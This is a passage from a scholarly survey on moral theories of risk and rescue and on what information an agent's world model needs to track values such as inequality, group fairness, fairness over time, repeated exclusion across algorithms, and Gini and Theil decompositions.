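Francis objects to the ex ante view with a case in which a random draw will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000, so the ex ante view implies that their claims are irrelevant and that you should save Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly false. He doubts that Frick can fix the view by adding concern for overall wellbeing. The addition would have to let statistical deaths outweigh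 Ted's without letting headaches outweigh a death, and a theory that could do both would no longer need the discounted claims.

Francis argues against the ex post view by imagining a lottery with 100 million tickets that kills whoever holds the winning one. You can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from breaking a finger. If Ted holds 99 million tickets, you should save him. If Bill is the only entrant and holds one ticket, you may prevent the broken fingers, since his risk is about a tenth of the risk of a fatal injury on an average American car trip. If 99 million people hold one ticket each, the ex post view implies that this is like Ted's case, because someone will almost certainly die. But each entrant's risk is the same as Bill's, so the broken fingers have become irrelevant only because other people have entered. Francis objects that the view therefore fails to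 consider people's claims one at a time.

In Francis's own view, how bad a harm would be if it happened determines whether a claim stays relevant. The harm multiplied by its probability determines whether the claim makes others irrelevant and how much it adds to the total. A small risk of death therefore always counts against a certain death, but can't make a broken finger irrelevant. Francis would save the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted. He would also remove a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million die rather than save 100 people from certain death.

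The main drawback is that preventing enough migraines can take priority over saving one Californian whom a killer will choose at random. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Making the screens causes air pollution, which he estimates might kill 100 to 330 people a year, but it is far from obvious that production should stop. Stopping seems more reasonable if a chemical leak from the factories would kill several known people with a rare allergy. So Francis gives identified lives no priority over the same number of statistical lives, but he is less willing to let trivial benefits to others outweigh them.

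His view also needs a rule for which designators to use. He offers one only for cases where the decision-maker and everyone affected have the same information.

### The rule of rescue

The rule of rescue is to save people in immediate danger, even when the same money would save more lives through prevention. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, describes it as both a strong impulse and a possible moral rule, since standing by while someone dies can seem intolerable. One defence is that prevention often gives each person very little. If 300 million people each have a two-in-ten-million risk of dying from a disease, halving the risk saves 30 lives, but the benefit to each person is no larger than the risk of an average car trip. Each of them could reasonably give up that benefit to save someone who is dying now.

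The medical ethicist Tony Hope replied with an example in which rescue parties of different sizes could save a miner. Each rescuer is safer in a larger party.

| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Every rescuer would prefer to be in the largest party, but that party loses ten lives to save one. Hope concludes that the small size of each person's risk is a distraction. Kelleher points out that the rescuers take on a new danger, whereas a health service that pays for dialysis instead of cholesterol drugs leaves people with risks they already had. Some of those people could also lower their risk through diet and exercise. He still favors prevention when it saves more lives.

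Identifying the person in danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule of rescue to apply. Someone who hears knocking from a collapsed mine has the same reason to dig, whoever is trapped there. If a test shows that a particular person will die of a disease in twenty years, the rule doesn't yet apply, because that person doesn't need rescuing today.

### Concentrated risk

Another reason to help identified people, given by the philosopher Norman Daniels, is that their risk is concentrated. In his example, which Kelleher discusses, Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets. Five other people each have a one-in-five chance of dying from the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either choice would save one life in expectation. Daniels would treat Alice, because she is worse off than any of the others. This is a distributional concern in the strong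 sense, since it depends on comparing Alice's risk with other people's.

Brock and Wikler answer that one of the five will be just as badly off later, so two equally strong claims compete. Kelleher thinks this makes claims depend too much on luck. If Alice had a 99% chance of dying, and a doctor cured someone's headache instead of helping her, she would have a complaint even if she survived. But he doubts that her stronger claim settles who should be helped. He imagines two automated firing squads, one about to shoot a single prisoner and the other about to shoot one of 1,000 prisoners at random. He sees no moral reason to stop the first rather than the second if only one can be stopped.

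Żuradzki shows that a concern for spreading chances can even favour unidentified people. Suppose five men will die unless you act, and you can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. Saving Anthony leaves the others with no chance of survival, while the alternative gives each of them a 25% chance. If chances are goods that people should share fairly, you have a reason not to save Anthony, the one man you can identify. Hare doubts that chances are goods of this kind, because someone who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living.

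Daniels allows that concentration of risk may matter only for breaking ties. If so, it gives a health service no reason to pay for one rescue when the same money would prevent several deaths.

Whether his argument requires knowing who is at risk depends on what "risk" means. If risk is judged from the available evidence, a test that revealed which of the five would die would remove the reason for preferring Alice, because that person would then face certain death too. If risk means objective chance, and a gene has already settled who will die, that person faced certain death even before the test, so the reason for preferring Alice was already absent.

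## What must a world model represent to track these values?

An agent choosing between rescue and prevention may need to know who is at risk, how large each person's risk is and whether anyone can tell who will die. An agent that cares only about total welfare needs much less information.

An abstraction is a map from a detailed description of the world to a coarser one. It supports a value only if any two worlds that it treats as the same have the same value. With φ for the abstraction, V for the value, and w and w′ for two worlds:

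if φ(w) = φ(w′), then V(w) = V(w′)

When this holds, the agent can work out the value from the coarse description alone. A model that keeps only the mean fails the test for inequality because it merges (6, 6, 6) with (2, 6, 10), but it passes for total welfare if the number of people is fixed.

In practice an agent can tolerate small errors. Rounding incomes to the nearest dollar fails the strict test but barely changes any index. The test also covers only what information the agent has, so an agent could pass it and still give the value no weight.

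| Value | What the model must keep | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | A sum | Without it, the agent cannot tell (2, 2, 2) from (6, 6, 6) |
| Inequality and priority for the worse off | The number of people at each welfare level | (6, 6, 6) and (2, 6, 10) have the same sum |
| Group fairness | Joint counts of group, decision and outcome | Separate totals for decisions and outcomes do not fix the error rates |
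| Fair chances | Each person's welfare in every possible state, and how likely each state is | The counts in each state are the same for Diamond's coin toss as for a gift to Ann |
| Fair treatment over time | Each person's record across decisions | Taking turns and always serving the same child give the same counts every day |
| Concern for identified lives | Each person's risks, and what the agent knows about who is who | Small and Loewenstein's donors gave more to recipients who had already been drawn |

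The order is rough. For example, a lender can keep the joint counts for group fairness without knowing anyone's welfare. Some versions of a value also need more or less than the table lists. Causal definitions of group fairness need a causal model as well as the counts. Ex post egalitarians need only the number of people at each level within each state, so they don't have to follow Ann from one state to another.

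The last row differs from the others because it also requires a fact about the agent. In Mahtani's example, the doctor's calculation changed with the names she used for the same two patients, so a model would have to record which names the doctor could match to which person, as well as facts about the patients.

### Summaries that go out of date

An agent that has settled on one formula can pass the test with fewer numbers than the table suggests. On the square-root view, it could store only the total, which is 7.03 for (2, 6, 10). Because the view is additive, if Ann rose from 2 to 6, the agent would add √6 − √2 to that total without looking up Ben's or Cara's number.

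An agent can calculate today's egalitarian score from the total and the Gini, but it can't always predict the score after an action from those two numbers. The distributions (2, 6, 10) and (1, 8, 9) both have a total of 18 and a Gini of 0.296. Giving 5 to the worst-off person changes the first to (7, 6, 10), with a Gini of 0.116, and the second to (6, 8, 9), with a Gini of 0.087. An agent that had stored only the total and the Gini could not predict which result it would get. A summary used for planning must therefore let the agent calculate the score after each available action as well as the current score. The number of people at each level is enough here, because the effect of the gift depends only on those levels.

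### Twenty-four doughnuts

Standard planning methods for artificial agents assume that the current state is Markovian, meaning that it contains everything relevant to what happens next and how good that is. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness often breaks this assumption because it depends on the past.

In their example, an agent hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat them at once. After the last doughnut, the room looks the same whether each child had 8 or one had 6, one 8 and one 10. To judge the process, the agent needs three things:

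- A status function turns the history so far into a number for each child. Here it counts doughnuts, giving (8, 8, 8) or (6, 8, 10).
- An aggregation function turns those numbers into a single score. It could be 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they aren't, or it could be their product, known as Nash welfare, which is 512 for (8, 8, 8) and 480 for (6, 8, 10).
- A rule determines when to assess fairness. Long-term fairness looks only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, such as after each dozen doughnuts.

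Whether an allocation is fair can depend on its timing. If the agent gives three children 8 doughnuts each, one child at a time, the counts are equal only at the end. If the children take turns, the counts are equal after every third doughnut. They can't be equal after every single doughnut, so a score for fairness at all times would have to allow some inequality.

Alamdari and colleagues give a more serious case, in which two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. One plan gives country A all of its vaccines in the first two months and country B all of its vaccines in the last two. The other gives each country 10,000 a month. Both plans are fair in the long term, but the first leaves A ahead at the end of each of the first three months, and early vaccines may prevent the most illness.

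An agent that assesses fairness repeatedly must also decide whether unfairness at different times can cancel out. It could score each moment separately and then combine the scores, or it could add up how far each person has been above or below the average over time and then compare the totals. The second method treats Temkin's two servants of God, who trade fortunes after 40 years, as equal, while the first counts inequality in both periods. The first vaccine plan looks unfair under either method, because B is never ahead.

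### Why counters are enough

The agent can keep a counter for each child and add 1 whenever that child gets a doughnut. The counters and the current state together are Markovian, so the agent doesn't have to remember the whole history. It could hand out 24 doughnuts to three children in about 282 billion different orders, but there are only 325 possible final tallies. The agent can forget the order because histories with the same tally have the same status, which is the sufficiency test applied to histories.

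If fairness is assessed in other ways, the agent has to remember different things. For monthly assessment, it has to keep track of the date. If the overall score is the sum of the monthly scores, the agent can forget past months, because they no longer affect which future is best. If the overall score is the worst monthly score, the agent has to remember the worst score so far.

Alamdari and colleagues prove which status functions a finite memory can track. The function must have finitely many possible values, and for each value, a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to recognise the histories that lead to it. Counting 24 doughnuts meets this condition, but counting an endless supply doesn't.

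They also tested whether agents could learn to use such memories. In a simulated shop, one doughnut came out of the oven at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers was at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer went to waste. Their method, FairQCM, learned from each real step and from imagined versions of it with different tallies in memory. It achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods. One of those stored the same tallies, so FairQCM's advantage over it came from the extra training examples, not from extra information.

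In a second simulation, a bank lent to four applicants from two groups and tried to give each group the same number of loans while making a 10% profit. Every method reached the profit target, and FairQCM had the best fairness score. Here its memory held only the gap between the two groups' loan counts, which was enough for a score based on that gap. It would not be enough for Nash welfare, because tallies of (1, 1, 1) and (8, 8, 8) have the same gaps but very different products. The simulations show that the mechanism works, but they are far smaller than any real bank's problem and don't show that it scales.

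A later framework, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), also adds a history to the decision process. For hiring, the history contains the applicants the agent has encountered and its decision about each.

### A memory that fades

Counters become a problem when there is no last doughnut. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that the number of possible tallies keeps growing, which makes learning harder. They propose a memory that gives less weight to older benefits:

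new memory = γ × old memory + benefit received now

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step, the memory cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), however long the process lasts. For γ = 0.9, that limit is 10 and a benefit loses half its weight after about 7 steps. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 and the same loss takes about 69 steps.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people and two resources to allocate at each step. Two of the people consistently benefited more from the resources, so an agent maximising only total benefit would keep favouring them. An agent with a complete memory did well when episodes lasted up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it allocated the resources no more fairly than an agent with no memory, while agents with fading memories still learned to share them.

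The result shows only that one learning algorithm struggled with ever-larger numbers, so long memories may still be workable. Each agent trained for a million steps regardless of episode length, which allowed only 100 of the longest episodes. The experiments also compared only complete, fading and absent memories. An agent that cares only about who is behind could instead store the gaps between people, which stay small as long as it treats them equally.

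A fading memory also fails the sufficiency test for anyone who cares about the full record. Suppose γ is 0.5. Ann received 2 in the last round and nothing in this one, while Ben received nothing in the last round and 1 in this one. Both have a memory of 1, although Ann has received twice as much. Kumar and Yeoh can defend the fading. They cite evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. They also describe a case where Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A complete memory would make her wait while he catches up, which may be unfair to her. But the tallies would be the same if Bob had been present all along and discriminated against, and fading treats the two cases alike. A designer who thinks only the discrimination calls for compensation should record who was eligible at each step instead of letting the memory fade.

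### The same people rejected everywhere

A person's record can also span several decision-makers. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) imagine three companies evaluating the same ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same pair, those two candidates get no offers, but if the three pairs don't overlap, everyone gets at least two. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a model that stores only those rates fails the sufficiency test for anyone who cares about repeated exclusion.

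Toups and colleagues record every failure in a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. They used it to study three commercial systems each for recognising speech, facial emotions and the sentiment of text. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on items that both other systems got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

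*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) called this pattern outcome homogenization and found that systems sharing training data reliably showed more of it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real job applicants screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants for many employers using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and follow the same person across companies. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce.

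The researchers also reran the algorithms to see how 939 applicants would have done elsewhere. Each would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. But when the simulation limited people to jobs connected to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers compared this with an earlier study that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study were consistent with companies deciding independently. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study's designers had made the résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them separately would reject some of them unusually often. The excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect both real differences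 between applicants and the shared method of assessment.

The pymetrics data also show that joint counts can be too coarse. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of them.

### More people excluded, or different people?

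Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom one firm narrowly passes over may be the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her are no longer available. The three-company example gives a different impression because it lets the number of people with offers vary.

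They also consider the reply that separate algorithms at least give more people a chance. They answer that a shared algorithm can include some randomness, and that separate algorithms can be entirely predictable. If nothing is known about the algorithms in advance, each of three candidates for two jobs has a one-in-three chance of missing out under either system.

This is a good reply about jobs, but it depends on one person's success using up a place. It doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where a system can work for everybody. It also doesn't cover interviews, because one person can have several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. If ten firms each interview a random quarter of applicants, about 6% of people get no interview. If all ten use the same ranking, 75% get none, although the number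 of interviews is the same. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview has little value to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from practice and encouragement.

An agent that wants to assess repeated exclusion needs the table of people and systems and the number of places available. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the agent also needs to know how decisions connect. The paper draws on legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it rules people out entirely instead of putting them at a mild disadvantage. A university's admissions test may look fair by itself and still be a severe bottleneck if most good jobs require a degree.

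### Setting the Gini to 0.3

A model that describes a distribution well enough to judge it can still be a poor guide to changing it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have incomes of 1, 3 and 14, and an agent is told to "set the Gini to 0.3". It could do this in at least three ways.

| Change | Incomes | Gini | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3, 14) | 0.481 | 18 | 6.47 |
| Cara gives 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben | (2, 6, 10) | 0.296 | 18 | 7.03 |
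| Cara gives 5 to Ben | (1, 8, 9) | 0.296 | 18 | 6.83 |
| The agent destroys 9 of Cara's income | (1, 3, 5) | 0.296 | 9 | 4.97 |

All three changes meet the target, but one leaves Ann as poor as before and another halves total income without helping anybody. If a person needs an income of 2 to afford medicine, only the first change lets Ann buy it.

Spirtes and Scheines analyse the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using an invented example in which total cholesterol is made up of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each can be low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one is high.

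| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so 61% of people with medium total cholesterol get heart disease. That is the right prediction for someone whose total happens to be medium. But if a doctor sets a patient's total to medium, the risk will be either 10% or 80%, depending on the drug. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

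A randomised trial might not reveal the problem. If every patient in the trial took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the result would be 10%, and doctors couldn't tell from it that another drug could produce 80%. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to report the whole range, or to say that the effect can't be determined.

Ambiguity doesn't always matter. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 30% for both ways of reaching a medium total, so the effect is determinate. The effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. Likewise, the way an agent reaches a given Gini might make no difference to some outcomes and a large difference to others, so whether the Gini is a safe target depends on which outcomes matter.

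### When a model can merge people

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) sets out conditions for a coarse causal model to be faithful to a detailed one. The main condition is that taking an action in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as translating the action into coarse terms and predicting the outcome with the coarse model.

An earlier definition required this only for particular probabilities and a chosen set of actions. Beckers and Halpern show that it is too weak, since two completely unrelated models can each count as a version of the other if the permitted actions are few enough. They add conditions in stages:

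- A uniform transformation must work whatever the probabilities of the background conditions are.
- In an abstraction, the translation of states also fixes the translation of actions, so nobody can choose a convenient translation to hide a mismatch. Every coarse state must also correspond to some detailed state.
- In a strong abstraction, every way of setting the coarse variables must correspond to an action in the detailed model.
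- In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable must also summarise its own separate set of detailed variables.

One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. If the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way, a model of the three group totals is faithful. This model works because the campaign can't change one voter's mind directly. An action such as "make voter 3 vote yes" has no clear translation into group totals.

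Some aggregates can't be set separately. For example, a grid has 10,000 black or white pixels, and the coarse model records how many are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The halves overlap, so any action that sets one count also restricts the other. Making the whole upper half black makes at least 2,500 pixels in the left half black too.

Total income and the Gini raise the same difficulty. Setting either one requires fixing everyone's income, which also sets the other. "Set the Gini to 0.3" therefore doesn't correspond to any action on incomes until someone also specifies the total. In Beckers and Halpern's terms, a model with the total and the Gini as separate variables is not a strong abstraction of a model of individual incomes. They conjectured that, under some restrictions, strong abstractions are always constructive, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*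 (2026) takes up that conjecture.

Specifying the total still may not be enough. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The distributions (2, 6, 10) and (1, 8, 9) have the same total and the same Gini, but Ann can afford medicine in only one of them. Total income is enough to predict total spending if everyone spends 80% of their income, but not if Ann spends everything she has and Cara spends half.

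An agent can avoid the ambiguity by using the Gini to judge results and choosing among actions it can describe fully, such as a particular tax and a particular benefit. It may not need to model every person. A tax authority that can change only the rate in each tax bracket could model the people in each bracket as one group if they all respond to the rate in the same way. That model might predict revenue correctly, but it would miss a change in inequality within a bracket. It could therefore meet Beckers and Halpern's conditions and still fail the sufficiency test.

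## What changes when group and population boundaries are redrawn?

Governments move tax brackets, redraw districts, form unions with other countries and revise racial categories. These changes can raise or lower a measure of inequality or fairness even when no one's welfare changes. A tax authority that models each bracket as one group takes the brackets as given, so its model leaves out the effect of moving them.

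Suppose one country has two people with incomes of 4 and another has two people with incomes of 8. Neither country has any inequality. If they merge, the union is (4, 4, 8, 8), with a Gini of 0.167. The egalitarian score that subtracts a penalty for gaps totals 24 for the separate countries (8 plus 16) but 21.6 for the union. The sum of square roots stays at 9.66, and the merger makes no difference on any other additive view either. An egalitarian can avoid this drop by following Parfit and treating everyone who ever lives as one population, but in practice almost everyone measures inequality inside some narrower boundary.

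### Inequality within groups and between them

The Theil index splits exactly into two parts, and the derivation takes one step. Write μ_g for the mean income of group g. For a person i in that group:

ln(xᵢ/μ) = ln(xᵢ/μ_g) + ln(μ_g/μ)

Putting this into the formula for the index and adding up group by group gives:

Theil = (sum of s_g × Theil_g) + (sum of s_g × ln(μ_g/μ))

Here s_g is the group's share of all income and Theil_g is the index for that group alone. The first sum measures inequality within groups. The second measures inequality between groups, which is what the index would be if everyone had their group's mean income. In (4, 4, 8, 8) the first sum is zero and the second is 0.057.

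For Ann, Ben and Cara, with incomes of 2, 6 and 10, the index is 0.162 however they are grouped. If Ann is in one district and Ben and Cara are in another, 83% of that inequality lies between the districts. If Ben is in one district and Ann and Cara are in the other, none of it does. In both cases the inequality between and within districts adds up exactly to the total, so the formula provides no basis for choosing one map over the other.

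People often read the between-group part as the inequality "due to" group differences. Deutsch and Silber discuss two meanings of this phrase, which the economist Anthony Shorrocks distinguished in 1980. The phrase could mean the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's mean income, or the inequality that would disappear if the groups had equal means but kept their internal inequality. With Ann in her own district, the first is 0.134 on the Theil index. Equalising the district means changes the incomes to 6, 4.5 and 7.5 and lowers the index from 0.162 to 0.021, so the second is 0.141.

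The mean logarithmic deviation gives the same answer on both readings because it weights each group by its share of the population, which stays the same when group means change. According to *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026), it is the only index that decomposes this way with population weights, and the Theil index is the only one that does so with income weights.

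### Less inequality in every group, more overall

In *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, Shorrocks (1984) showed that the only indices that can be calculated from each group's size, mean and inequality are those that split additively, as the Theil index does, and rescalings of them. A closely related condition, subgroup consistency, requires overall inequality to rise when it rises in one group and falls in none, provided the groups' sizes and means stay fixed.

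The Gini fails this test. In the following example, each group keeps its size and its mean of 12.

| | Incomes before | Incomes after | Gini before | Gini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (4, 12, 20) | (7, 7, 22) | 0.296 | 0.278 |
| Group B | (11, 13) | (12, 12) | 0.042 | 0 |
| Everyone | | | 0.227 | 0.233 |

The Gini falls in both groups but rises overall. Gaps between members of the same group shrink from 34 to 30 in total. But the person in group A who drops from 12 to 7 was level with group B and is now well below it, and the gaps between members of different groups grow from 34 to 40. The Theil index falls in both groups and also falls overall, from 0.098 to 0.096.

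Other popular measures have the same fault. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, warns that one of them is the average income of the poorest 20%. Suppose a country has two regions of five people each. The two poorest people in the first region have 10 and 20, and the poorest person in the second has 50. A policy raises the 10 to 11 and the 50 to 60, but lowers the 20 to 15. The average income of the poorest fifth rises in each region, but it falls from 15 to 13 in the country as a whole, where the poorest fifth is the two people from the first region.

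Economists usually split the Gini into a within-group term, a between-group term, and a remainder that appears when the groups' incomes overlap. In *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, Heikkuri and Schief (2026) derive a split with only two terms, which follows uniquely from their axioms. This split makes the Gini easier to report but can't make it consistent. In the example above, if the within-group term falls along with both groups' Ginis, the between-group term has to rise, even though neither group's mean has changed.

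### One Europe or twenty-seven countries

Whether Europe has become more equal depends on whether its countries are measured together or separately. In *The facts of the European (EU27) income convergence*, the economist Branko Milanovic treats the European Union's 27 current members as a single population and finds that their Gini fell from 0.415 in 1993 to 0.35 in 2023. Over the same period, the average Gini of the individual countries rose from 0.29 to 0.31.

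Poorer countries caught up. If everyone had their own country's mean income, the Gini would have been 0.25 in 1993 and 0.14 in 2023. Further catching up would not reduce inequality much more. Milanovic calculates that if all 27 countries had the same mean income and kept their internal inequality, the Gini would still be about 0.32.

Filauro, Parolin and Valetto (2025), in *What explains recent trends in income inequality in the European Union?*, found the same pattern among working-age households between 2007 and 2019. The Theil index for the EU fell by 12%, and its between-country part fell by more than half, while inequality within countries rose by about 6% on average. They also cite an earlier estimate that differences between countries made up about a fifth of inequality in the EU, whereas differences between states made up at most 1% in the United States. Measuring inequality country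 by country in the EU would therefore miss much more of the total than measuring it state by state in the United States.

Europe has become slightly less equal if we judge each country separately, but much more equal if we judge the union as a whole. The case for judging countries separately is that national governments still run most taxes and benefits. Filauro and colleagues answer that the EU increasingly coordinates welfare policy, so it needs to know what happens across the whole union. They point out that a relatively poor Swede may be in the middle of the EU distribution, while a Bulgarian in the middle of Bulgaria's distribution may be near the bottom of the EU's. Which of them has the stronger claim to help depends on which population the decision-maker is responsible for, and we can't determine that from the data.

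### Moving one person can raise both averages

Suppose two groups have members at welfare levels {4, 7, 10} and {1, 2, 3}. If the person at 4 moves to the second group, the first group's average rises from 7 to 8.5 and the second's from 2 to 2.5, although all six people are exactly as well off as before. Both averages rise whenever the person who moves is below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. In this case the gap between the averages also grows, from 5 to 6, so someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that people had become better off and more unequal.

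Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) found a medical example, which they named the Will Rogers phenomenon after the American humorist. Rogers is supposed to have joked that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Patients first treated for lung cancer in 1977 had better six-month survival than patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964, overall and within each of the three main stages of the disease. But the later patients had been given new kinds of scan, which often revealed small secondary tumours that doctors would previously have missed. Patients with these tumours were now assigned to a worse stage. They were sicker than the others in the stage they left and healthier than the others in the stage they joined, so survival improved in both.

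Moving patients between stages can't raise overall survival. Feinstein and colleagues attributed the rise in overall survival to earlier detection, which means survival is counted from an earlier date. When they grouped patients by symptoms, which a new scanner doesn't change, survival was similar in the two periods.

The same arithmetic can make both groups look worse, since both averages fall if the person at 4 moves back. A dispute about life expectancy in the United States centres on this possibility. Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2012 that white women without a high school diploma had lost about five years of life expectancy between 1990 and 2008. But far fewer Americans were leaving school without a diploma than in earlier generations. If those who would once have dropped out but now graduated were healthier than the remaining dropouts and less healthy than other graduates, life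 expectancy could fall in both groups without anyone dying sooner.

Bound, Geronimus and colleagues (2015) tested this by comparing the least educated quarter of each birth cohort, whatever qualifications its members had. They found little evidence of a dramatic fall in survival, but white people in this quarter, especially women, had not shared in the general improvement. Novosad, Rafkin and Asher (2022) used finer ranks and found that mortality did rise among middle-aged white Americans between 1992 and 2018, almost entirely in the least educated tenth.

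These findings are consistent, because a bad trend in the bottom tenth can largely disappear in an average for the bottom quarter. The group's shrinkage seems to have exaggerated the original figure, but it didn't create the whole problem.

### Fairness that reverses when groups merge

Regrouping can also reverse a comparison of rates, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lender has two branches.

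| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| First branch | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Second branch | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both branches | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

Women are approved at a higher rate than men at each branch but at a much lower rate overall, because most women apply to the branch that refuses most applicants. Each branch passes the four-fifths rule, but the lender as a whole fails it.

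The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked at each department separately and found little sign of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

The right breakdown depends on the question, and it isn't always the finer one. The department is the right unit for judging whether admissions committees discriminated, because departments made the decisions. But Bickel and colleagues thought that schooling and upbringing had steered women towards crowded fields with fewer resources, and someone who objects to that will find the relevant evidence in the overall figures. Similarly, if women apply to the lender's second branch because it is closer to home, the breakdown by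 branch may be grounds for excusing the branch managers, but not for excusing a head office that told the second branch to be strict because of who lives nearby.

Redrawing groups can make the conflict between fairness criteria disappear. In the earlier lending example, the base rates were 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If we form two new groups, each containing a representative half of A and a representative half of B, both have a base rate of 35% and the impossibility results no longer apply. Nobody would accept this as a solution, because people may face discrimination as members of A or B but not as members of a random mixture. The theorems take the groups as given, so the reason for caring about particular groups must come from outside the theorems.

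### Intersections

A rule can be fair to each group on a list but unfair to people who belong to two of them. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants, and approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It approves half of the Black applicants, half of the white applicants, half of the men and half of the women. Demographic parity holds by race and by sex, but every Black woman and every white man is rejected. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use a similar example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

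The problem can arise when groups are split but not when they are merged. If two groups that don't overlap have the same false positive rate, their union has that rate too, and if a score is calibrated for each group, it is calibrated for both together. A designer might therefore check only the smallest groups, but their number grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 smallest groups, or about 59,000 groups of all sizes if some attributes can be left unspecified. With 100,000 applicants, the smallest groups have fewer than 100 members on average. If 30% of a group that size is refused, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and many groups would therefore seem to be treated unfairly just by chance.

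Kearns and colleagues respond by weighting each violation by the size of the group. An auditor searches for the group with the worst weighted violation, the learner adjusts the rule, and the two repeat this until the auditor finds no serious violation. The search is as hard as a standard machine learning problem that has no efficient general solution, though ordinary learning methods often do well enough in practice. The weighting also has a moral drawback, because it gives the weakest protection to people with the most unusual combinations of attributes. A 20-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population counts the same as a 0.2-point gap for everyone.

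### Calibration for many groups at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, including overlapping groups. This partly addresses Hu's objection that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will usually be miscalibrated for others.

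The basic method corrects one group at a time. Suppose some women over 60 have a score of 0.3, but 40% of them default. The designer raises their score to 0.4, which lowers the mean squared error among them by 0.1², or 0.01, then looks for another group with a mismatch and repeats the step. A correction may upset an earlier one, but the process must still end. If the designer ignores mismatches that affect less than 1% of people or are smaller than 5 percentage points, each step lowers the overall error by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the process takes at most 40,000 steps, and usually far fewer in practice.

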